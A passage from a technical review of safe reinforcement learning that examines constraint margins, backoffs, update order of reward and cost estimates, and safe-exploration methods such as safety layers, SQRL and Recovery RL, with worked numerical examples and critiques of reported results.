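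The fallback in step 2 is most useful while the margin is large. An agent that predicts more than 3.4 volts for every current will probably choose a low current, and it still has 0.2 volts to spare. When the margin is small, an empty list may mean a real violation is unavoidable, in which case the fallback can only limit its size.

### Two battery-charging studies

The first study used a simple electrical model of a battery. The agent had to raise the charge from 20 to 70 per cent of capacity as fast as possible, and its reward at each step was minus the squared distance from the target. Kandel and Moura compared DrQ with an ordinary DQN whose reward was reduced by 1 for each step above 3.6 volts. They trained each method 10 times, for 25 episodes each time.

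After the first episode, 3 of DrQ's 240 exploratory episodes (1.25 per cent) had a violation. Violations occurred in about eight time steps, or 0.023 per cent of the total. Kandel and Moura describe DQN as consistently unsafe, although 6 of its 10 runs ended with a policy that applied no current, which is safe but doesn't charge the battery. DrQ's charging improved steadily from episode to episode.

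The second study used an electrochemical model, which tracks the cell's temperature and the lithium concentration inside it. The agent can charge the cell faster with this model because it can enforce the physical limits directly instead of using voltage as a proxy. The two limits that mattered were on the electrolyte concentration at one electrode and on the temperature.

| | Electrical model | Electrochemical model |
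|---|---|---|
| Permitted risk | 2% | 5% |
| Steps per episode | 140 | 350 |
| Steps with a violation under DrQ | 0.023% | 4.82% |
| Computing time per episode, DrQ | 5.6 s | 362 s |
| Computing time per episode, DQN | 3.8 s | 90 s |

In the second study, DrQ performed 31 per cent better than DQN on average and broke the concentration limit less often and less severely. It broke the temperature limit more often, which Kandel and Moura attribute to its faster charging. Its episodes took four times as long to compute as DQN's, but this was still only about a quarter of the 1,400 seconds of charging they simulated. Kandel and Moura also helped DQN by adding a rule that cut the current to zero when the concentration became too low, because DQN tended to choose the maximum current in early episodes, which depleted the electrolyte and crashed the simulation.

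Kandel and Moura consider both results consistent with the permitted risk, but they compare the first study's limit of 2 per cent with the share of episodes that had a violation, and the second study's limit of 5 per cent with the share of steps. The second study's rate of 4.82 per cent is about 17 steps in an average episode, so the share of its episodes with a violation could have been far above 5 per cent. The first result is also less certain than it looks, because even if the true rate were 3 per cent, 240 independent episodes would produce three or fewer with a violation about 7 per cent of the time.

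### Why small TD errors can be misleading

Kandel and Moura acknowledge that TD errors only indicate the model's true error, and that the theoretical guarantee does not carry over exactly. A TD error compares one estimate with another. If an action leads to a state whose true constraint cost is 1, but the network predicts 0 for both the action and the state, the TD error is 0 and the true error is 1. A network that predicts zero everywhere has no TD errors until the agent incurs a cost.

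The sampled errors are neither independent nor from one fixed distribution, because successive steps of an episode are similar and the policy keeps changing. They are also likely to be smaller than errors on new transitions, because the agent measures them on the transitions it used to fit the network. Finally, they come only from states the agent has visited, so an agent that has never charged a nearly full battery has no errors from that region, but the same margin applies there.

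The risk also grows with the number of unsafe actions. If a state has 50 of them and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing because its cost is underestimated, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The agent will then often take it, since in battery charging the unsafe actions are the high currents with the highest expected reward. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe a similar effect, the optimizer's curse, in which the decision that looks best on one set of data often disappoints on the next. A worst-case approach reduces this effect, but DrQ's margin is based on the errors of all stored actions, not only those that passed. Later methods correct the cost estimates themselves.

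The argument for placing $q$ in the immediate cost also assumes that outcomes are predictable. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and an action leads to a violation of 0.1 volts in one case out of twenty, and otherwise costs nothing. The tightened cost of the violation is 0.2, but the action's average cost is 0.01, so an underestimate of a tenth of $q$ is enough for the action to count as feasible. Discounting can also reduce the estimated cost of a violation. The target for $D$ has no discount factor, but Kandel and Moura's formula for the TD error includes one, set to 0.5 in the first study. If the agent discounts costs at that rate, a violation three steps ahead counts for an eighth of its size.

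Nothing protects the agent during the first episode. The margin affects how the agent scores that episode afterwards, but not how it acts at the time, and DrQ was about as safe as DQN at that stage. The count of 240 episodes excludes these first episodes. The agent meets artificial violations before real ones only if its random actions happen to enter the margin without crossing the limit. Kandel and Moura suggest using prior knowledge to choose the starting margin, but the first episode would still be unprotected.

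Errors can also keep the margin too large. If a voltage sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 volts, even perfect predictions will leave TD errors of about that size near the limit. With $\sigma$ at 3, the agent permanently gives up 0.03 volts of the allowed range. Random outcomes have the same effect. An action whose constraint cost is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability has a correct $D$-value of 0.1, but its TD errors will always be plus or minus 0.1. Kandel and Moura accept that noise can permanently exclude some safe actions, and that the margin may oscillate or grow if the network fails to converge. They also assume that the environment doesn't change over time, since old data would otherwise keep producing large errors. To reduce excessive caution, they propose a second network that predicts the TD error for each state and action, so that the margin can differ between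 them.

The experiments don't show how much the safety margin matters, because Kandel and Moura never ran DrQ with $q$ set to zero. Their agent also differs from DQN in having a separate cost estimate, a feasible action set and a restricted reward target, any of which could account for the improvement.

### Backoffs in process control

Chemical engineers have tested margins, which they call backoffs, more directly. They usually set them from the outcomes of simulated runs instead of TD errors. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) recommends the smallest backoff that achieves the required probability of satisfying the constraints, because too large a backoff may leave no feasible policy. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis (2020) adjusted the backoffs and the policy together for a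 simulated bioprocess.

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, brought backoffs to constrained Q-learning. Their agent predicts the worst future value of each constraint instead of the total violation:

$$G(s_t,a_t) \approx \max_{t' \ge t}\, g_{t'}$$

An action is feasible if $G(s,a) + b \le 0$, where $b$ is the backoff. Suppose a reactor must stay below 420 kelvin and the agent predicts a peak of 415. Then $G$ is −5, and the action is feasible with a backoff of 4 but not 8. Because $G$ can be negative, it measures how much room is left, and engineers can change the backoff without retraining the network. In DrQ, by contrast, every change of $q$ changes the costs that $D$ has to predict.

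After training, Pan and colleagues simulate 1,000 batches and adjust $b$ until the share that violate a constraint equals the permitted risk. This measures the safety of whole batches directly, so errors in $G$ matter only if they lead to violations. They test the same agent with and without backoffs on two simulated processes. In the first, algae-like bacteria produce a blue pigment, with limits on nitrate and on the ratio of pigment to biomass, and a permitted risk of 1 per cent. The second is a chemical reactor with limits on temperature and volume, and a permitted risk of 10 per cent.

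| Process | Backoffs | Batches with a violation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment | no | 82% | 0.169 |
| Pigment | yes | 1% | 0.166 |
| Reactor | no | 44% | 680 |
| Reactor | yes | 9% | 532 |

The paired agents differ only in the margin, so this is much clearer evidence than the battery studies provide. The backoffs reduced the amount of product by 2 per cent in the first process and by 22 per cent in the second. A standard model-predictive controller, planning with average values for the uncertain quantities, broke a constraint in 53 and 66 per cent of batches. An optimiser that ignores variation tends to operate right at the limit, where small disturbances push it over.

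These results don't measure safety during training, which took place entirely in simulation. The agent chose its exploratory actions from the full range, and its backoffs were negative at first, which loosened the constraints. The nitrate limit, for example, started at 1,300 milligrams per liter instead of 800. The pigment agent trained on 200,000 batches of ten days each, which would take over 5,000 years in a real plant. Pan and colleagues tuned and tested the backoffs on the same simulated process, so the 1 per cent depends on how closely a real plant matches the simulation.

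Engineers can calculate a backoff without repeated simulation, but at the cost of more caution. Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that works for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation $s$:

$$b = s\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}}$$

At a permitted risk of 2 per cent, this margin is seven standard deviations, although about two would be enough for a normal distribution. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) notes that such margins keep the process far from its limits, and multiplies them by a tuned factor between 0 and 1. Any factor below 1 improves performance but removes the general guarantee.

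### A Wasserstein margin in home energy management

The closest later test of a margin based on Wasserstein distance comes from Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*. Their agent controls the heating, battery and car charger of a simulated house in Wellington, New Zealand. It must minimise costs while charging the car to 80 per cent before each departure, and the uncertainty lies in when and how far the owner drives. The agent learns a policy with Lagrange multipliers instead of a feasible action set, and the margin reduces its cost budget:

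$$\tilde{d} = d - \rho L - \frac{B}{\sqrt{\eta}}$$

Here $L$ measures how much the total cost changes when driving behavior changes, and $B$ is half the range of possible total costs. The second term allows for unfamiliar driving behavior, and the third allows for variation between episodes.

Yuan and colleagues prove that an agent whose expected cost is at most $\tilde{d}$ satisfies the chance constraint for every distribution in the ambiguity set. But at their permitted risk of 10 per cent, the last term is 1.58 times the whole range of possible costs. An agent can then meet the tightened budget only if no possible cost exceeds the original budget, and in that case it needs no margin. The same restriction applies at any permitted risk below 25 per cent. In practice, Yuan and colleagues replace $B$ with the standard deviation of recent episode costs, so the proof doesn't cover the margin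 they tested.

Yuan and colleagues tested this practical margin with the system's guard switched off, to see what the agent itself had learned. The guard is a hand-written rule that forces the car to charge when time is running out. They averaged the results over 15 training runs. The margin reduced the share of seven-day periods in which the agent exceeded its budget for missing charge from 17.7 to 9.0 per cent, just within the permitted 10, and raised annual costs by about 1 per cent. The car still left with less than 80 per cent charge on 205 days a year, compared with 245 without the margin, because the budget tolerates small shortfalls.

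They also trained agents with the margin on deliberately unfavorable driving patterns. This did not help, and the rate of 12.7 per cent was above the permitted risk, although the difference could be due to chance. When the guard was on, the car met its target every day, with or without these measures.

Raising the radius from 0 to 0.10 more than halved the number of days with too little charge and added 202 New Zealand dollars to the annual cost. At a radius of about 0.035, however, the second term alone uses up the whole budget. Yuan and colleagues then hold the budget at a small positive minimum, so a larger radius does not tighten the constraint further. Starting with too strict a budget causes the same problem. When they cut the daily allowance for missing charge to a tenth, the agent exceeded it almost twice as often.

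## The order in which reward and cost estimates are updated

The target for the reward estimate $Q$ depends on the feasible action set, which is computed from the cost estimate $D$. In some methods, $D$ also depends on the action selected using $Q$, so each estimate is trained using the other while both are still changing.

Two-phase Q-learning gives $D$ larger learning rates than $Q$. DrQ fits $D$ first, without using $Q$. Constrained DQN updates $Q$ first and then trains $D$ on the cost of the new greedy action.

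### A target of 10 or 1

Suppose there is no discounting, and a move with no reward leads to a state with two actions. One breaks a constraint and has a reward of 10, and the other is safe and has a reward of 1. The agent has already learned both rewards, but it has only just recorded the violation, so $D$ is still zero for both actions.

If the agent updates $D$ first, the violating action is removed from the feasible set, so the target for the earlier move is 1. If it updates $Q$ first, the set still contains both actions, so the target is 10, and this error lasts until the next pass through the data.

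Now put the choice at the end of a chain, $s_0 \to s_1 \to s_2 \to s_3$, with the two actions at $s_3$. Before the agent discovers the violation, the moves from $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ all have a value of 10. In each pass, the agent computes its reward targets from the $Q$-values of the previous pass and adopts them in full:

| After pass | Values at $s_2$, $s_1$, $s_0$, cost first | Values at $s_2$, $s_1$, $s_0$, reward first |
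|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 10 | 1, 10, 10 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 10 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The correction takes longer to reach states further from the choice, but updating reward first adds only one pass at each state. The order matters even less with smaller learning rates. At a rate of 0.1, the values at $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_0$ take 21, 37 and 51 passes to fall below 2 if the agent updates cost first, and one more pass each if it updates reward first.

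The outdated values reduce the agent's reward but not its safety. When the agent reaches $s_3$, it checks the current $D$ and takes the safe action. But if a safe route worth 2 is also available from $s_0$, the agent instead takes one that now earns only 1.

### Separate learning rates

In two-phase Q-learning, the learning rate for $Q$ divided by the rate for $D$ must shrink to zero. The sum of the learning rates over a period determines how much an estimate can change. When the rates sum to 1, an estimate closes about 63 per cent of its gap to a fixed target. With rates of $1/k$ for $Q$ and $k^{-0.6}$ for $D$, the rates for $Q$ sum to 1 between updates 100,000 and 272,000, while those for $D$ sum to about 123. $D$ therefore has time to settle before $Q$ changes appreciably.

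In their convergence proof, Chow and colleagues first show that $D$ converges, which it can do without $Q$, and then replace $D$ with its limit in the update for $Q$. Convergence alone doesn't justify this replacement, because an action is classed as feasible only if $D = 0$. If the entry for a harmless action starts at 1 and each update removes only part of the error, the entry approaches zero but never reaches it, so the action is never classed as feasible. The test therefore needs a positive tolerance unless the entries for all harmless actions start at exactly zero and stay there.

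The learning rates no longer have to differ if the agent uses a tolerance. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues proved this for an agent with ranked objectives in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent learns one Q-function per objective and, for each objective, considers only actions within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best on every higher-ranked objective. If low constraint cost ranks first and reward second, the method closely resembles two-phase Q-learning.

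Their proof takes the estimates in order, starting at the top of the list. The top estimate converges because no other estimate affects it. Once its errors are small enough, the set of permitted actions stops changing, and learning the next Q-function becomes an ordinary learning problem with a fixed set of actions. All the estimates can use the same learning rate, so the separation in two-phase Q-learning is one way to prove convergence in the tabular case, but not a requirement.

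The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state. As printed, this condition rules out ties, so no state can have two perfectly safe actions, but the proof also works if the condition applies only to actions with unequal values. The smallest difference is usually unknown. A tolerance of 0.1 will permanently admit an action with a 5 per cent chance of incurring a cost of 1.

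Shrinking the tolerance to zero during training avoids having to guess, but it can bring back the original problem. Suppose the error for a harmless action falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the tolerance falls as $1/k$. After 100 updates the error is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.01, so the action fails the test and will keep failing. Skalse and colleagues recommend reducing the tolerance very slowly. Their proof also requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, so it guarantees a safe final policy but not safe training.

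A version with a neural network and a replay buffer was tested on three tasks. It matched an ordinary DQN's reward on a cart-balancing task while staying quite safe. On a grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest method but earned no reward. At a simulated road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as a random agent. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the learning rates or the update order.

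### Training cost on its own minimum

Kandel and Moura first define $D$ using the action with the highest $Q$-value, then redefine it using the minimum of $D$ over feasible actions. They say this lets DrQ learn the reward and cost estimates without separate timescales. Two-phase Q-learning already used a minimum, so its $D$ was also independent of $Q$. Skalse and colleagues' argument supports Kandel and Moura's conclusion for estimates stored in tables, provided the tolerance is suitable and the safety margin eventually stops changing, but it does not cover the neural networks that DrQ uses.

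The paper is inconsistent about the order. In the appendix, the agent updates $D$ first so that the update for $Q$ can use the latest feasible set. The instruction in the pseudocode is only to fit "$Q$ and $D$", and a programmer who followed that order would update $Q$ first.

The drawback of this independence is that $D$ describes the safest possible continuation, which may not be the one the agent follows. As in two-phase Q-learning, this mismatch is harmless if the budget is zero and costs are never negative, because the agent then chooses only among cost-free continuations. For actions that fail the test, $D$ may underestimate the costs the agent would go on to incur, but the agent avoids those actions anyway.

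When the limit is positive, relying on $D$ can lead the agent to exceed it. Suppose a car gains speed whenever it changes lanes, the traffic always looks the same, and the limit is one lane change in any two steps. A lane change passes because its two-step cost is 1 if the car keeps its lane at the next step. But at the next step, another lane change passes for the same reason, so the car changes lanes at every step, twice as often as the limit allows.

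A tolerance has the same effect on a smaller scale. If an action costs 0.02 each time and the agent could always stop taking it, a tolerance of 0.02 allows the action at every step. After 50 steps, the total cost is 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the top-ranked objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 for this tolerance and a discount factor of 0.99.

Taking a minimum also favors actions whose costs the network underestimates. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) raises this problem for agents that learn from a fixed data set, where a minimum over all actions includes some that are not in the data. Its method, FOCAL, approximates the minimum by training a state-value function with an asymmetric loss.

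FOCAL also trains its reward estimates without a feasible set, to avoid the instability of learning reward, feasibility and policy jointly. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) separates them in a similar way and describes the result as highly stable. The order of updates cannot matter in either method, because neither estimate uses the other. But the reward estimate again includes rewards that the agent can reach only by breaking a constraint. In the example with 10 and 1, the target would stay close to 10 permanently if the data included the violating action. Both methods take feasibility into account later, when they train the policy.

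### Training cost on the new greedy action

Constrained DQN updates its reward estimate before its cost estimate $D$. This order makes sense because $D$ is meant to predict the cost of the current policy, which depends on the reward estimate. However, the feasible sets in the reward target come from the old $D$.

The delay can be longer than one pass, because Kalweit and colleagues build each cost prediction from the prediction for a horizon one step shorter. When the greedy action changes, the one-step cost $D_1$ is unaffected, since it covers only the current action. $D_2$ is correct after one pass, $D_3$ after two, and $D_5$, which the lane-change limit uses, after four. In the meantime, updates to $Q$ may change the greedy action again.

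Learning may never settle at all. Take the car with a limit of one lane change in two steps, and start with a policy that always keeps its lane:

- Changing lanes once and then following this policy costs 1, which is within the limit. The next policy therefore changes lanes.
- Under the new policy, changing lanes has a two-step cost of 2 and fails. Keeping the lane has a cost of 1 and passes, so the next policy keeps its lane.

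The algorithm is back where it started, so it alternates between the two policies forever. Reversing the order of the updates cannot prevent this, because neither policy is the best choice within its own feasible set.

Giving $D$ a much larger learning rate does not bring the method under the standard theory either. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) states the usual theorem for two estimates that learn at different speeds. It requires the fast estimate to settle at a value that is a Lipschitz continuous function of the slow one, so a small change in the slow estimate can change that value only proportionally. Two-phase Q-learning trivially meets this condition because the limit of $D$ doesn't depend on $Q$. In Constrained DQN, raising one action's $Q$-value from 0.99 to 1.01 can switch the greedy action and change $D$ by the full cost of a violation.

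In their driving experiment, Kalweit and colleagues used one network with separate outputs for $Q$ and the lane-change predictions. Training one output changes the shared layers, which also shifts the other output, so the two updates are less separate than they appear in the pseudocode. Neither Kalweit and colleagues nor Kandel and Moura compared the two orders in otherwise identical agents.

### Proofs in which feasibility is the slower estimate

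Later proofs for agents with a separate policy network do not always make the cost estimate faster than the reward estimate. Each row of this table lists the quantities from fastest to slowest:

| Method | Order of learning speeds |
|---|---|
| Two-phase Q-learning | lowest achievable cost, reward |
| Reachability Constrained RL | reward and safety values together, policy, Lagrange multiplier |
| RESPO | reward and cost values together, policy, probability of violation, Lagrange multiplier |

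The proof in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the policy as fixed while the agent learns that policy's reward and safety values. The agent can learn either value without first learning the other, because both describe the same policy.

RESPO comes from Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Its agent estimates the probability $p(s)$ that it will break a constraint at some point after state $s$. Where $p$ is low, the agent pursues reward subject to the constraint. Where $p$ is high, it concentrates on reducing cost. The agent learns $p$ from the states its own policy visits:

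$$p(s) \leftarrow \max\{\mathbf{1}[s \text{ is unsafe}],\; \gamma\,p(s')\}$$

Ganai and colleagues want $p$ to describe the safest policy, so they update it more slowly than the current policy. A poor early policy may fail from a state that a better one could handle safely, and updating $p$ too quickly would wrongly count that state as inherently unsafe. Two-phase Q-learning can learn feasibility quickly because the minimum in its update already corresponds to the best possible behavior, however badly the agent is acting.

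Ganai and colleagues tested this by setting the learning rate for $p$ higher and lower than their theory requires. Both changes reduced reward and made the agent too cautious. At the higher rate, $p$ tracked the failures of the current policy, and at the lower rate, the Lagrange multiplier could become very large before $p$ had converged. These results are direct evidence that relative learning rates matter, at least for RESPO, but they don't show which of two updates should come first within a step. The convergence theorem covers only finite problems and guarantees a locally optimal policy.

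Implementations often don't meet these conditions. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) trained robots to reach a series of goals under safety rules that can change from one stage to the next. Their agent updates its safety estimate, then its reward estimate, and then the target networks for both. Their convergence proof relies on two timescales, but the algorithm uses one learning rate for both estimates. Two-phase Q-learning requires the ratio between the two learning rates to keep growing, so even a fixed ratio of 100 to 1 would not be enough.

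### Target networks, stored data and new margins

A target network can make the order of the updates irrelevant. If the agent computes feasible sets from this slow-moving copy of $D$, updating the main network first has no immediate effect on them. Suppose the main network's estimate for the violating action jumps from 0 to 1, the copy moves 1 per cent of the way towards it at each step, and the tolerance is 0.1. The copy takes 11 steps to exceed the tolerance, and the reward target stays at 10 until then. If the agent refreshes the copy only every 10,000 steps, the delay can be almost 10,000 steps.

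Using the main network avoids this delay, but the reward target can then jump between 10 and 1 whenever $D$ crosses the limit. Target networks are meant to prevent such rapid changes. The pseudocode for Constrained DQN does not specify which copy of the cost network determines the feasible sets.

Old transitions in the replay buffer remain usable as long as the environment doesn't change, because they record what followed an action and the agent chooses the next action again each time it computes a target. But stored values that depend on old estimates, such as a feasible set or a cost calculated with an earlier safety margin, go out of date. DrQ avoids outdated costs by storing the constraint value $g$ instead.

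A new margin also makes $D$ out of date. If $q$ falls by 0.05, the cost of every stored step still inside the margin also falls by 0.05. Until the agent refits $D$, each of these steps has an extra TD error of −0.05, which comes from the new margin and not from a mistake about the battery. DrQ sets its next margin from the TD errors, so measuring them too early could distort that margin. To avoid this, the agent in the appendix recalculates the costs, fits $D$, measures the TD errors and then chooses the next margin.

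### Several constraints at once

When each constraint has its own $D$, minimising each one separately can miss a conflict between the constraints. Suppose a car is about to move into a gap between a lorry and a van. Once there, braking will bring it too close to the van behind, at a cost of 1, while holding its speed will bring it too close to the lorry ahead, at a cost of 2. The lowest achievable cost is 0 for the lorry constraint, by braking, and 0 for the van constraint, by holding speed. Moving into the gap therefore passes both tests, even though the car will then have to break one of the constraints.

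The same thing happens when several robots try to avoid each other. In an example from *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), any two of three agents could avoid a collision from their current positions, but the three together still come too close. The paper calls the regions where this happens "leaky corners". Finding them exactly requires a model of all three agents' relative motion, which is hard to compute, so the method steers the agents away from a somewhat larger region that is easier to define.

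For each constraint, DrQ takes the minimum cost over the actions that satisfy all the constraints. If such an action exists, every minimum is zero. If none exists, as in the gap, the formula is undefined and the result depends on the fallback. When it acts, DrQ falls back on the action with the smallest vector of costs, which here is braking. If the cost targets also use braking for both constraints, a cost of 1 for the van constraint carries back to the earlier move, which is correctly ruled out. But if the cost targets use each constraint's own minimum instead, both costs are zero and the earlier move is wrongly allowed.

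When budgets are zero and costs are non-negative, a simpler solution is to add the costs together and learn a single $D$, because the total can be zero only if every constraint has a cost of zero. Braking then has a total cost of 1 and holding speed has a total cost of 2, so the minimum is 1 and the move into the gap fails. However, a single total does not show which constraint is at risk, and it cannot enforce a separate positive limit for each.

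When constraints unavoidably conflict, the agent needs an order of priority. Kalweit and colleagues put safety above the keep-right and comfort rules. Ganai and colleagues tested a ranking with two simulated drones that had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. Avoiding the walls came first, staying more than 0.5 meters apart came second, and staying within 0.8 meters of each other for communication was a soft constraint. The drones always avoided the walls and nearly always kept far enough apart. They broke the communication limit midway, when one had to wait for the other.

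Ranking the constraints weakens the guarantee for reward. For an arbitrary tolerance, Skalse and colleagues' bound covers only the top two objectives, so a reward ranked below two constraints has no such bound.

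## Keeping exploration safe (2018 to 2026)

An agent that learns its constraint costs from experience has its worst estimates at the start of training, when it also explores the most. DrQ leaves its first episode unprotected, and Constrained DQN avoided the problem by learning from a fixed batch of data. Guarantees about training as a whole don't necessarily prevent early failures. Lagrangian methods, for instance, typically limit only the average violation, as *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. An agent that fails in each of its first 100 episodes and in none of the next 9,900 has an average failure rate of only 1 per cent.

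Since 2018, several groups have built checks that the agent applies to each action before taking it. Most of these checks depend on something the agent has before training starts, such as logged data, practice on an easier task or a controller that is already safe.

### A safety layer that looks one step ahead

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) considered agents that control physical systems and must keep a measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data center, below a limit. They note that an engineer could train a classifier on old data to rule out unsafe actions when there are only a few to choose from. Their agent's actions are continuous, so it cannot check them one by one.

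Their solution is a simple model of the next step. If $h(s)$ is the measured quantity, the model predicts

$$h(s') \approx h(s) + m(s)^\top a$$

A small neural network takes the state as input and outputs $m(s)$, the effect of each component of the action on $h$. The prediction is linear in the action, so the agent can calculate the nearest acceptable action directly. If the policy proposes $\hat a$ and the limit is $C$, the safety layer replaces it with

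$$a = \hat a - \lambda\, m(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{h(s) + m(s)^\top \hat a - C}{m(s)^\top m(s)}\Big\}$$

The numerator of the fraction is the predicted overshoot. Suppose a ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9, $m(s)$ is (0.1, 0) and the policy proposes a velocity of (1, 1). The predicted position is 0.95, so the overshoot is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 0.05/0.01 = 5. The corrected velocity is (0.5, 1), so the ball approaches the wall more slowly but keeps its sideways speed.

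With several constraints, the layer calculates a $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction. This gives the nearest safe action if at most one constraint needs correcting at a time. Dalal and colleagues found that corners, where two walls are close, caused no trouble in their tasks.

Dalal and colleagues trained the model in advance on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each episode ran until a time limit or the first violation, so collecting the data could cause up to 1,000 violations per task. They compare stopping early to what an operator can do in a real plant, which is to set a stricter limit than the true one and let a conservative backup controller take over when the agent reaches it. The variety of the data mattered more than how well the model fitted it. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode, the prediction error fell, but the safety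 layer worked less well.

They then added the layer to DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy network to output actions with high $Q$-values. In two tasks the agent steered a ball towards a moving target inside a bounded region, and in two others it flew a spaceship between walls. With the safety layer, the agent broke no constraints in any of 10 runs per task. Penalising the agent for coming within a set margin of the walls left many violations at all six margins they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

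*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists this method among those that are unsafe during training. That criticism is fair only for the random episodes before reinforcement learning begins.

The bigger limitation is that a failure can be unavoidable well before it appears in the prediction for the next step. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 meters per second, can brake at up to 5 meters per second squared, and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. It needs 40 meters to stop but covers only 2 meters per step, so the layer does nothing until the car is about 2 meters from the wall. If the predicted overshoot is then 1 meter, the formula gives a braking rate of 200 meters per second squared, 40 times what the car can do.

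Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, long-term effects can make their goal unattainable. They argue that many physical systems respond within a few steps, and they leave some slack for inertia. The layer starts correcting the ball when it is 0.1 from the edge of a region 1 unit wide, and the spaceship when it is 0.05 from the walls. The slack is enough only if it exceeds the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed and would be 160 meters for the car at 40 meters per second.

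### Practising where failures are tolerable

A safety critic predicts further ahead, because it estimates the probability of failing at any later point. But the agent has to see failures to learn that probability. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which lets the agent fail in a practice task, such as a simulation or a slower version of the real task. SQRL then uses the critic to filter the agent's actions in the real task.

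The agent receives a signal $f(s)$, which is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. The update target for the critic is

$$y_D = f(s) + \big(1 - f(s)\big)\,\gamma_c\, D(s',a')$$

With no discounting, $D$ would be the probability of ever failing. The filtered policy $\bar\pi$ keeps the original policy's preferences among the actions that pass:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } D(s,a) \le \ell \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

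The agent samples several actions, discards those whose predicted risk is above the limit $\ell$, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. On the simulated robots, this was usually an action that steadied the robot but left it little chance of earning more reward in that episode. During practice, the agent picks actions whose predicted risk is only just below the limit, so the critic learns where the boundary lies.

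The default settings, $\gamma_c = 0.7$ and $\ell = 0.1$, make the test much looser than a 10 per cent limit on the chance of failure. An action that is certain to lead to failure seven steps later has a $D$-value of $0.7^7$, or about 0.08, so it passes. A robot with a 4.7 per cent chance of failing at each step has a $D$-value of 0.099, so it also passes every time, but it has a 99 per cent chance of failing within 100 steps.

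### Whose behavior the critic should predict

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does next. Suppose it can step onto a narrow bridge, where it must either walk straight on, which is safe, or step sideways into lava. An untrained policy steps sideways half the time, so the critic gives stepping onto the bridge a risk of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.245, and the filter blocks it. But an agent with a filter would never step sideways, so the bridge is safe for that agent.

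Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on recent episodes collected with the filtered policy. If they used all the agent's past experience, including early random behavior, even cautious actions would look dangerous because of the reckless ones that followed.

Their implementation departs from this reasoning by sampling the next action $a'$ in the update target from the unfiltered policy. The critic is too pessimistic at the start, so a filtered target would reject too many safe actions. But with an unfiltered target, the critic learns the risk of continuing without a filter, so the bridge keeps its value of 0.245 until the policy learns not to step sideways. In the new task, a Lagrange penalty on predicted risk pushes the policy to learn this.

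### Results in three domains

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated domains. The unconstrained agent in the table is soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness as well as performance.

| Task after practice | Failures with SQRL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past two lava pits | 1% of episodes | All methods learned the task, but only SQRL was safe while learning |
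| Walk on four legs at 0.4 m/s, after practice at 0.3 m/s | about 5% | The unconstrained agent fell about three times as often |
| Turn a cube in a robot hand, further than in practice | fewest drops of any method | The unconstrained agent performed better |

Changing the limit also changed how much risk the agent took in the lava task. At 0.05 it walked around the pits, and at 0.2 it took the short path between them.

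These failure rates leave out the practice phase, which lasted 50,000 steps in the lava task, 500,000 on the walking robot and a million with the cube. The omission doesn't matter if practice takes place in a simulator, but on a real robot, failures during practice would count too.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that, in the new task, every policy keeps its discounted failure probability below the limit. The proof assumes that the critic makes no errors and that the practice data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. The second assumption conflicts with the purpose of the method, since a robot that has practiced at 0.3 meters per second has little experience of the states it will reach at 0.4. Srinivasan and colleagues don't claim that their experiments meet these conditions, and name unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a problem for future work.

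### Handing control to a recovery policy

A filter can only choose among the actions that the task policy proposes. If the robot is already off balance, all of them may be unsafe. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a second policy, the recovery policy, for these situations. The task policy proposes an action, and if the action's predicted risk is above the limit, the recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy ignores reward and learns only to minimize $D$.

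In Recovery RL, the agent records each outcome under the action that the task policy proposed, even when a different action was taken, as in the action replacement that Krasowski and colleagues describe. The task policy therefore learns that proposing an unsafe action leads to a retreat. Unlike SQRL, Recovery RL does not penalise risk in the task policy's objective.

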